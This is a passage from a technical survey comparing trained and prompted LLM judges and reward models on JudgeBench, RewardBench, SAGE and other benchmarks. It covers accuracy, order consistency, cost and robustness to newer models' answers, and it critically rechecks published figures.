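| 8, filtered | 89.8% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
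| 32, filtered | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 samples scores 3.1 points higher than one random sample, and 4.9 points higher with the filter. But one random sample scores two points lower than always taking the most likely token. Compared with taking the most likely token, voting gains 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter, so much of the gain from voting only recovers what random sampling lost. Most of the benefit comes from the first eight samples.

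On questions with checkable answers, the judgments seem to share the same errors. Summing 32 of them added less than a point, and a scalar model trained on the same preference data did better, at 66.7%. With the correct answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM reached 91.6%, so its errors came mostly from failing to solve the questions. Filtering the judgments helped more than adding votes. Keeping only the one judgment out of 32 that the filter rated highest raised accuracy on checkable answers to 65.2%. On RMB, the same rule also scored 65.2%, but keeping half the judgments scored 70.3%. Perhaps correct solutions are often in the minority on hard questions, whereas judgments of helpfulness benefit from averaging.

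The paper also argues that sampling can do better than a larger model. On RewardBench, summing 32 judgments from the 27B model scored 88.5%, about the same as the 88.4% from a single judgment by a 671B version. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 sampled judgments, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Sampling in parallel keeps the waiting time short, but each sample still adds computation, which matters when a judge has to score millions of answers in training.

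### Reasoning only on doubtful pairs

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without reasoning. *CAMEL* (2026) has the judge give a verdict first and measures the margin between the probabilities of the verdict tokens. The judge writes a reflection and a second verdict only if the margin is small.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained Qwen3 models to judge either immediately or after reasoning. In fast mode, the first token is the verdict, "A" or "B". Fast-mode training uses a version of the Bradley-Terry loss on the two probabilities, plus a penalty for probability that goes to any other token. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the model to slow mode, which is trained with GRPO and reasons before giving a verdict. The model reasons about a pair only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B",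 and the other falls as more probability goes to other tokens.

| 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Always slow | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Hybrid | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| Tokens saved by the hybrid | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The hybrid loses almost no accuracy. Average time per pair fell only from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, even though a fast verdict takes about 0.1 seconds, because the model still reasoned through 61% of all pairs. The time saved depends heavily on the mix of questions, and the hybrid saves almost none on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks.

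Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3-8B, is a stronger baseline. It averaged 83.2% on these benchmarks without generating any text, but it was trained on 20 million annotated examples, while the hybrid used 20,000 pairs. The hybrid may therefore be more useful for working with limited training data than for saving tokens.

The hybrid answered 5,687 pairs without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors. Wu and colleagues see room for better routing, because on 18% of JudgeBench pairs the fast verdict was right and the slow one wrong. Perfect routing between the two modes would score 90.3% on that benchmark. That figure overstates what routing could achieve, since some of those fast verdicts must be lucky. Two judges guessing independently would score 75% by the same measure, because at least one of them would be right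 on three-quarters of the pairs.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use agreement between samples instead of token probabilities. Their model, E-GRM, gives five quick answers and stops if at least four agree. If not, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chooses one. On the MATH problems, E-GRM skipped reasoning 58% of the time. The ablation gives these figures:

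| Version | Accuracy | Computation (trillion operations) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of scorer | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 |

The paper's text claims a 62% cut in waiting time and a 49% cut in computation, but these figures imply cuts of about 35% and 33%. The 49% is the increase in computation when the model always reasons, not the saving. The accuracy figures appear to measure whether the model solves the problems, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it judges other models' answers. They do suggest that a learned scorer can choose better than a vote.

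It is risky to accept a pairwise verdict just because repeated samples agree. A judge that chooses at random gives at least four matching verdicts out of five 37.5% of the time. A judge with a firm bias gives matching verdicts every time, so agreement would never trigger further reasoning on the pairs it always gets wrong. Token probabilities have the same weakness when a model is confidently wrong. Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger prompted judge doesn't catch these errors, because the first judge's verdicts on them don't look doubtful.

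### Breadth against depth

Longer reasoning helps only on some questions. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a general model that writes very long chains of reasoning, on 300 pairs from RewardBench. It scored 95.6% on reasoning questions but only 73.3% on safety. Its overall score of 84.9% was below the 86.0% that DeepSeek-GRM scored on the full benchmark with a single judgment. R1 wasn't trained as a judge, so the length of its reasoning isn't the only difference between the two models. JudgeLRM's bonus for longer reasoning didn't help either.

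Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, asked what the extra tokens should contain. They rewrote sampled rationales in two styles. A broad rationale merges the principles from several samples and compares the answers on each principle. A deep rationale first solves the question, then uses that solution to judge the answers on at most three principles. RM-R1's prompt makes a similar split between chat and reasoning questions.

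Two published examples show how broad and deep rationales can each fail. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the answers is in English. The broad rationale penalizes that answer for its language, while the deep one concentrates on the history and favors it. In the second, a chemistry question, the broad rationale favors a wrong answer because that answer discusses more of the options, while the deep one works out the reaction and finds the mistake.

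The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 rationales in an ordinary, broad, deep or mixed style, then trained it further with GRPO on 21,000 pairs, with a reward based only on the verdict. The mixed version learned from broad rationales for preference questions and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. The figures are averages across five benchmarks.

| Rationales | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
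|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After fine-tuning, breadth helped on preferences and hurt on correctness, while depth did the opposite. After GRPO, the deep judge caught up with the broad one on preferences, but the broad judge fell almost five points behind the ordinary one on correctness. A developer who could use only one style would do better with depth, although Zhang and colleagues present the two as complementary.

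Depth also used the fewest tokens, averaging 702 per judgment, compared with 731 for the mixture and 824 for breadth. The mixed judge mostly learned by itself when to use each style. Its rationales matched the intended style on 73% of test questions after fine-tuning and on 95% after GRPO, although the reward never depended on style.

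## Accuracy and consistency compared with prompted judges

When a paper reports that a trained evaluator beats prompted judges, it may have made any of three comparisons.

Comparing a trained evaluator with its own base model, prompted to do the same job, measures what the training added. Comparing it with a larger or newer prompted model helps a developer choose between the two, but does not separate the effect of training from differences in size and age. Testing the evaluator on data like its training data shows whether it learned its task, but is weak evidence of how it will perform on other tasks.

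Fine-tuned judges' results can differ greatly between tests. A Vicuna model that Huang and colleagues trained on JudgeLM's data agreed with GPT-4's labels on 82% of JudgeLM's own test pairs. On JudgeBench, which uses harder, unfamiliar questions, the published JudgeLM models scored between 25% and 36%. Part of that drop comes from JudgeBench's stricter scoring.

### How JudgeBench works

To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart even though one is objectively right and the other wrong. They took questions with checkable answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Of 1,400 knowledge questions, 347 qualified. GPT-4o-mini also checked the answers, because the automatic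 checker sometimes rejected correct answers over their formatting.

The final set has 350 pairs. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Length doesn't help either, since correct and incorrect answers both average about 562 tokens.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit for picking the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time, so the score is almost the same as consistent accuracy. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the chance level, although a judge that guessed independently in each order would score only 25%.

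### Gains over the same base model

The company Skywork built the best fine-tuned judges in the study on Llama-3.1. Tan and colleagues also tested the original Llama models, prompting them to give their own answer before judging.

| Questions | 8B, prompted | 8B, Skywork | 70B, prompted | 70B, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 38.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Reasoning | 45.9% | 54.1% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
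| Mathematics | 44.6% | 73.2% | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| Coding | 33.3% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| All | 40.9% | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.4% |

Training raised the small model's score by 12.57 points and the large model's by 5.14. The large model's gain amounts to 18 pairs out of 350, and each score has a margin of error of about five points, so that gain could be partly luck. Neither model improved at judging code.

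A comparison with the base model can also overstate the benefit of training. The 7B version of Prometheus 2 scored 34.9%. Its base model, Mistral-7B, scored 7.4% with one prompt, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments, and 6.6% with another, declaring a tie in 618. Training clearly helped, but much of the 27-point gain came from teaching the model to attempt the task at all. The Skywork comparison is more informative because the Llama models could already judge to some extent.

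### Why most fine-tuned judges scored below 50%

Eight of the ten fine-tuned judges scored between 13% and 40%. Tan and colleagues describe these scores as significantly below the random baseline. But separate guesses would be expected to score 25%, and only PandaLM was clearly below that. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments.

Several of the failures had little to do with judging ability. PandaLM and JudgeLM had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 judgments, with outputs such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The two Skywork judges, which use newer base models, always gave a usable verdict and were inconsistent on 18%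 to 19% of pairs. The low scores are therefore better evidence against judges from 2023 and early 2024 than against training judges in general.

Contradictions also affect the comparison with scalar reward models. Skywork's scalar model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, nine points more than the company's fine-tuned judge of the same size. But counting half of the judge's contradictions as correct, which gives its average accuracy when it sees each pair in only one order, raises its score to 62.9%. The scalar model led because it can't contradict itself, which is useful in practice, and not because it was better at finding errors.

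Tan and colleagues found that small reward models match much more powerful language models, but this finding needs some qualification. Skywork's 27B reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%. A reward model would score 50% by guessing, and four of the five reward models scored exactly that on coding.

### Against larger and newer prompted models

In 2024, training made up for a large difference in model size. Skywork's 8B judge did about as well as the prompted Llama-3.1-70B (52.3%). Its 70B judge did about as well as the prompted Llama-3.1-405B (56.9%) and GPT-4o (56.6%).

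The match with GPT-4o makes the trained judge look somewhat better than it is, because JudgeBench consists of questions that are hard for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only for a verdict, and the better prompt added 5.7 points, slightly more than training added to Llama-3.1-70B.

Prompted models that reason at length did far better than any trained evaluator in the study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. Tan and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy at answering the same questions. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 54.6% of them. The benefit of training a small model to judge may therefore be limited if the model can't solve the problems.

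Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges, some released as late as March 2026, on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks. Their JudgeBench accuracy is based on one judgment per pair, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores above. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in their test and 56.6% in the original JudgeBench test. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the order was swapped, which allows a rough conversion. An asterisk in the table marks figures calculated by adding or subtracting half of these contradictions.

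| Judge | Trained to judge | Accuracy in one order | Contradicts itself | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | Yes | 62.9%* | 18.9% | 53.4% |
| Skywork, 70B | Yes | 66.6%* | 18.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 64.5% | 36.7% | 46%* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 66.4% | 25.3% | 54%* |
| GPT-oss 120B | No | 85.4% | 11.5% | 80%* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 95.6% | 2.2% | 95%* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95%* |

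The asterisked figures for prompted models may be a few points too high, because the accuracy figures seem to leave out ties, but the gap is still very large. Norman and colleagues also disabled or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so these models might do better in normal use. But JudgeBench has been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen some of its questions in training.

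Trained evaluators have improved too. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported 82.0% on JudgeBench for their judge based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with rewards for its reasons, and Whitehouse and colleagues reported a consistent accuracy of 60.0% for J1 at 70B. Both groups were evaluating judges they had trained themselves. The scores are well above their baselines but below what the strongest prompted models achieved in early 2026.

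### RewardBench and its successor

On RewardBench, the older collection of answer pairs, the same kinds of evaluators are much closer together.

| Evaluator | Trained to judge | Who reports the score | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Norman and colleagues | 95.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | No | Norman and colleagues | 94.4% |
| J1, 70B | Yes | Its developers | 93.3% |
| Fast-slow hybrid, 8B | Yes | Its developers | 92.0% |
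| Llama 3.3 70B, J1's base | No | Norman and colleagues | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, J1's base | No | J1's developers | 85.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, the hybrid's base | No | Norman and colleagues | 82.9% |

The two scores for Llama 3.3 70B differ by almost four points, perhaps because the two groups used different prompts or averaged their results differently. J1's gain from training is 7.9 points over its developers' own baseline and 4.1 points over the independent one. When developers run the baseline themselves, the effort they put into its prompt is worth checking.

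High RewardBench scores may also reflect training on data similar to the benchmark's. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models reached 97% on its mathematics and coding pairs but only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect contamination, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, a dataset that overlaps with the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

The questions in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. SAGE, a test of consistency, takes most of its questions from RewardBench 2. In the version that SAGE's developers ran, a judge chooses the best of four answers, so a random choice is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

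Rankings from one benchmark don't carry over well to another. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a small difference in kappa on MT-Bench can move a judge many places.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw accuracy makes judges look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 84.8% on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.49. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can't explain most of the gap, because with three evenly balanced options it would be one third, and 84.8% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.77. The accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the same benchmark fell from 85% to 66% when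 they included ties, which would give a kappa of 0.49 by the same calculation.

### Consistency before and after training

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, which tests judges without labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. In SAGE-Easy, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In SAGE-Hard, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as a judge in reinforcement learning compares answers from a single policy.

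SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers switch places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change for the verdicts to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

For example, suppose a judge compares three answers in pairs and sees each pair in both orders, making six judgments. It prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever answer comes first when it compares A with C. Its instability is 1/3, and changing one judgment gives the ranking A, B, C. If it instead prefers C to A in both orders, its instability is 0, but its preferences are circular, and two judgments must change to give a consistent ranking.

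The second measure adds little for these judges. Every unstable pair requires at least one change, so a model with an instability of 0.530 over 15 pairs must have at least 7.95 violations. That model had 8.13, so nearly all of the violations came from order effects and very few from circular preferences.

Feng and colleagues tested six trained judges and their base models. The figures below are for instability, so lower is better.

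| Trained judge | Easy, base | Easy, trained | Hard, base | Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.429 | 0.213 | 0.815 | 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.429 | 0.369 | 0.815 | 0.643 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.765 | 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.573 | 0.440 |

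M-Prometheus-3B, a multilingual judge from the Prometheus family, had an instability of 0.245 on SAGE-Easy, less than half the 0.530 of its base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. JudgeLRM-3B started from the same base model but barely improved on the easy pairs and got worse on the hard ones. The choice of training data and method evidently matters a lot. Feng and colleagues blame biases in JudgeLRM's training data, but they didn't test this by retraining it on other data.

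Some of the improvement on SAGE-Hard may come from the answer format. SAGE's prompt allows ties, and a tie in one order with a win in the other order counts as unstable. A judge guessing at random among three options would have an instability of 0.67, while one guessing between two would have 0.50. Tan and colleagues note that Prometheus 2 has no tie option. If M-Prometheus doesn't either, its drop from 0.687 to 0.490 on the hard pairs is about as large as the drop for a random guesser when the tie option is removed. The score of 0.245 on the easy pairs is too low to explain this way.

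The test also doesn't show whether a stable verdict is right. A judge that declared every pair a tie would get a perfect 0 on both measures. Feng and colleagues found that instability was closely related to error rates on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 13 models, and to errors on pairs designed to make the worse answer look better. But all 13 were prompted models, and training could weaken the link, for example by teaching a judge to apply the same superficial rule in both orders.

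Newer prompted models were mostly more stable than these trained judges. Qwen3-4B, with no training as a judge, had an instability of 0.126 on SAGE-Easy and 0.388 on SAGE-Hard. Its instability was about half of M-Prometheus-3B's on the easy pairs and lower than that of all six trained judges on the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable overall, at 0.072 and 0.250. Prompting a model to write one rubric per question and use it for every pair also reduced instability by 16.1%, although training reduced it by 21% to 35% on SAGE-Hard in the five cases where it helped.

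### Comparing flip rates across studies

Norman and colleagues measured the position flip rate, which is almost the same as SAGE's instability. The median across their prompted judges was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. Both figures are lower than M-Prometheus-3B's 0.245, but this does not necessarily mean that prompted judges are more consistent than trained ones.

But the two studies didn't test the same set of judges on the same pairs with the same prompt. The prompted group includes some of the largest models of early 2026, while M-Prometheus-3B has 3 billion parameters and a base model from 2024. The pairs also make a big difference, as the results for two models in both studies show.

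| Prompted model | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | SAGE-Easy | SAGE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.087 | 0.269 |

GPT-4o-mini's flip rate varies fourfold between the easiest and hardest sets. JudgeLRM-7B's rate also varies with the test set. Its developers measured a rate of 15.5% on JudgeLM's test pairs, less than half its rate on SAGE-Easy. Flip rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing judges on the same pairs.

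People aren't perfectly consistent either. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions and found an instability of 0.145 on easy pairs and 0.332 on hard ones. These figures are higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but a different student judged each ordering of the two answers, so they include disagreements between people as well as order effects.

### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

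Consistency can also mean giving the same verdict when asked the same question again. Norman and colleagues measured this at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next token, so high repeatability is expected. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge they tested, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, a bias that repeating the same judgments would not have revealed.

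On JudgeBench, its repeatability was 0.979 and its accuracy 64.5%. MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable, at 0.878, but right on 86.8% of pairs.

The same can happen with scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two prompted open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
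|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more repeatable of the two but the less accurate. The study was small, and all the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the correlations may not apply to answers from modern models. The human raters also agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them.

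Agreement across both orders of the responses is a stronger check than agreement across repeated runs, though it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Skywork's 8B judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 81.1% of JudgeBench pairs, but about a third of those verdicts were wrong.

### Costs, and when training is worth it

Automatic judging costs far less than human grading, whether the judge is trained or only prompted. A full run of SAGE needs 19,500 judgments. Feng and colleagues estimate that an inexpensive commercial model could make them for under $7, while human graders would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. The estimate for the model covers only the text it reads, but having it write short explanations would add only a few dollars.

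The case for training a small judge depends on how it compares with other models. The table estimates the cost of a million judgments from the prices Norman and colleagues list for each model they tested. It assumes that each judgment uses 1,911 input tokens, the average on SAGE-Hard, and 200 output tokens.

| Prompted model | JudgeBench accuracy | Cost per million judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 85.4% | about $410 |
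| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | about $420 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | about $1,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | about $2,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | about $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | about $14,600 |

These are list prices from April 2026, without discounts, and longer explanations would raise them. Even so, a small model isn't necessarily cheaper to use. GPT-oss 120B has open weights, costs about the same as Qwen 3 8B, and is far more accurate.

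Most trained judges were more accurate and more consistent than their own base models, so a team that has to use a particular small model still has good reason to train it. If a team can choose its model, it should first try a strong open one with a careful prompt. Whether training an equally accurate small judge would then save money depends on the number of judgments and on which model the judge would replace. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 could save up to $14,600 per million judgments, but replacing GPT-oss 120B could save at most about $410.

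## New formats, new questions and newer models

A trained judge's weights stay fixed while developers ask for different kinds of verdict, users ask new questions, and the models it evaluates keep improving.

Training lowers the average loss over the training examples, so it can't distinguish between two rules that give the same verdicts on those examples. Suppose 80% of weak models' wrong answers contain a visible arithmetic slip, like the $295 total for the bookshop sum. A judge that spots slips and otherwise guesses is right on 90% of pairs. Stronger models make fewer slips and more often misread the question. If only 30% of their wrong answers contain a slip, the same judge is right on 65%. Likewise, if every training prompt has the same wording, a model that ignores the instructions gets the same loss as one that follows them.

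### Early judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the four 2023 judges in their study on one another's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. In three of the sets, the judge decides which of two answers is better. In Prometheus's set, the judge scores a single answer, and performance is measured by how well its scores correlate with GPT-4's.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
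|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The judges failed worst when the format changed. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there, so these judges did fairly well on unfamiliar data as long as they were still comparing two answers. Prometheus, which was trained to score one answer at a time, did worse than random guessing on pairs. Its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose by 30 points when the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, was the only judge that did reasonably well on both, but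 it is also nearly twice the size of JudgeLM and PandaLM.

The four judges also did poorly on longer conversations. All had been trained on single exchanges, and on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

### New instructions and examples

Huang and colleagues also report that fine-tuned judges gain nothing from better prompts, while proprietary models gain a lot. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1% and left PandaLM's unchanged. But the examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, and they helped GPT-3.5 on one test and hurt it on another. The better evidence is that an instruction to reason first helped GPT-3.5, but JudgeLM and PandaLM ignored it.

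In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked the judges to consider one quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. Auto-J scored 58.3% on a test of factual answers with a prompt about factuality, and 59.6% with its usual prompt. The prompt made little difference to Prometheus either, and they conclude that both judges had lost the ability to understand instructions. But their result on SALAD-Bench, where the judge has to pick the safer of two answers, contradicts this, because a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

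Prompted judges are sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two prompted judges on ten questions each, using two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that anyone who switches to a prompted judge still needs to test each new prompt.

### Are fine-tuned judges only classifiers?

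Huang and colleagues infer from these failures that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". Their main evidence is that a plain Vicuna classifier and the much smaller DeBERTa nearly matched a Vicuna that wrote out its judgments. The three models also gave similar verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 between any two was 83 to 85, compared with about 65 between each model and GPT-4. Their F1 against the test's labels was only 68 to 72, so they probably shared many errors.

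This doesn't show that the three models would behave alike on unfamiliar data, because models that fit the same labels well tend to agree on a test drawn from the same source. DeBERTa did fall far behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because it reads only 512 tokens and many of the pairs are longer. It also did better than the fine-tuned judges on most of a benchmark where the worse answer looks better. Auto-J gained 15 points from an instruction about safety, which shouldn't happen with a pure classifier for one task. Each model trained on one dataset with one prompt template, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fine-tuning in general from those of narrow fine-tuning.

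A later comparison was more favorable to generative evaluators. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers and reasoning verifiers on solutions to questions in 14 subjects, then tested both on those subjects and on separate science, medical and law benchmarks. They report consistent gains in every domain for the verifier that, unlike JudgeLM and PandaLM, reasons about a whole solution before answering "Yes" or "No". It also learned from rationales by QwQ-32B, a larger model, and averaged ten rationales per solution, so better training data or extra computation could explain part of its lead.

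*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) suggests that the reasoning matters more than the form of the verdict. It describes a scalar model that uses a generated chain of reasoning to score an answer. Ordinary scalar models tend to overfit, but this one did better than a generative model on two benchmarks unlike its training data.

But reasoning alone didn't guarantee good results. Lee and colleagues also trained a verifier that checks a solution step by step. It did well on mathematics but was not competitive across the 14 subjects. They partly blame the filter on its training data, which kept a rationale only if it agreed with the label of every step up to the first error. Another model had assigned those labels, some of them wrongly. If a rationale matches each label with probability 0.95, it passes the filter 77% of the time on a correct solution of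 5 steps, but only 21% of the time on one of 30 steps. Cleaning the data this way can therefore leave mostly short solutions for training, while the verifier has to judge long ones in use.

### Newer reasoning judges

Reinforcement learning hasn't solved the problem either. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested several judges on When2Call, a set of pairs about whether and how a model should call an external tool. RM-R1 had a consistent accuracy of 19.9% at 14B and 23.9% at 32B, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A prompted Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%. The larger RM-R1 could still judge other material, reaching 54.3% on JudgeBench. Its prompt tells it to classify every question as chat or reasoning, and a decision about a tool call may fit neither.

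These figures don't prove that training caused the lower scores. RM-R1 starts from Qwen2.5, which is older than Qwen3, and the comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5 prompted to do the same job. Still, six other fine-tuned judges from outside the group also scored below Qwen3-8B, at 42% to 56%. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that RM-R1 and JudgeLRM scored well below its own judge on unfamiliar benchmarks, but that comparison is uneven because its judge can look up outside evidence.

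One remedy is to train on more kinds of task. FARE's data covers pairwise choices, single ratings, finding the first wrong step, and checking an answer with or without a reference. After training, FARE-8B scored 80.3% on When2Call. Its score for finding wrong steps rose from 38.3 to 63.5, and its JudgeBench accuracy from 48.3% to 55.7%. One judge can evidently learn several formats together. But the training data included all of these task types and tool-use pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how FARE would do on a new format.

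### Answers from newer models

Every judge in regular use will have to evaluate better models over time, and Singh and colleagues studied this change. They sorted the models that wrote their answers into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the olympiad-style problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer. For each base model and training recipe, they trained one judge on weak models' answers (J_weak) and another on strong models' answers (J_strong), using the same questions for both.

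They then tested each judge on both kinds of answer. Writing Acc_strong and Acc_weak for consistent accuracy on strong and weak models' answers, they define four differences:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong)

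For Ministral-8B trained with fine-tuning and DPO together, the four accuracies are:

| | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Trained on strong answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |

FutureProof is 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46, so the judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. RefreshAdvantage is 60.86 − 53.26 = 7.60, the gain from retraining on strong answers. BackCompatibility is +2.10, so the newer judge was also better on the old answers. CompatibilityShift is −2.04, so even the newer judge did worse on answers unlike its training data.

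The largest gain from retraining was 7.6 points. The paper's text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the accuracies in its appendix show that judge gaining 4.4 points. The table below, calculated from the same accuracies, covers all nine mathematics judges on questions that were not in their training data.

| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
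|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Fine-tuning | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | Fine-tuning | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

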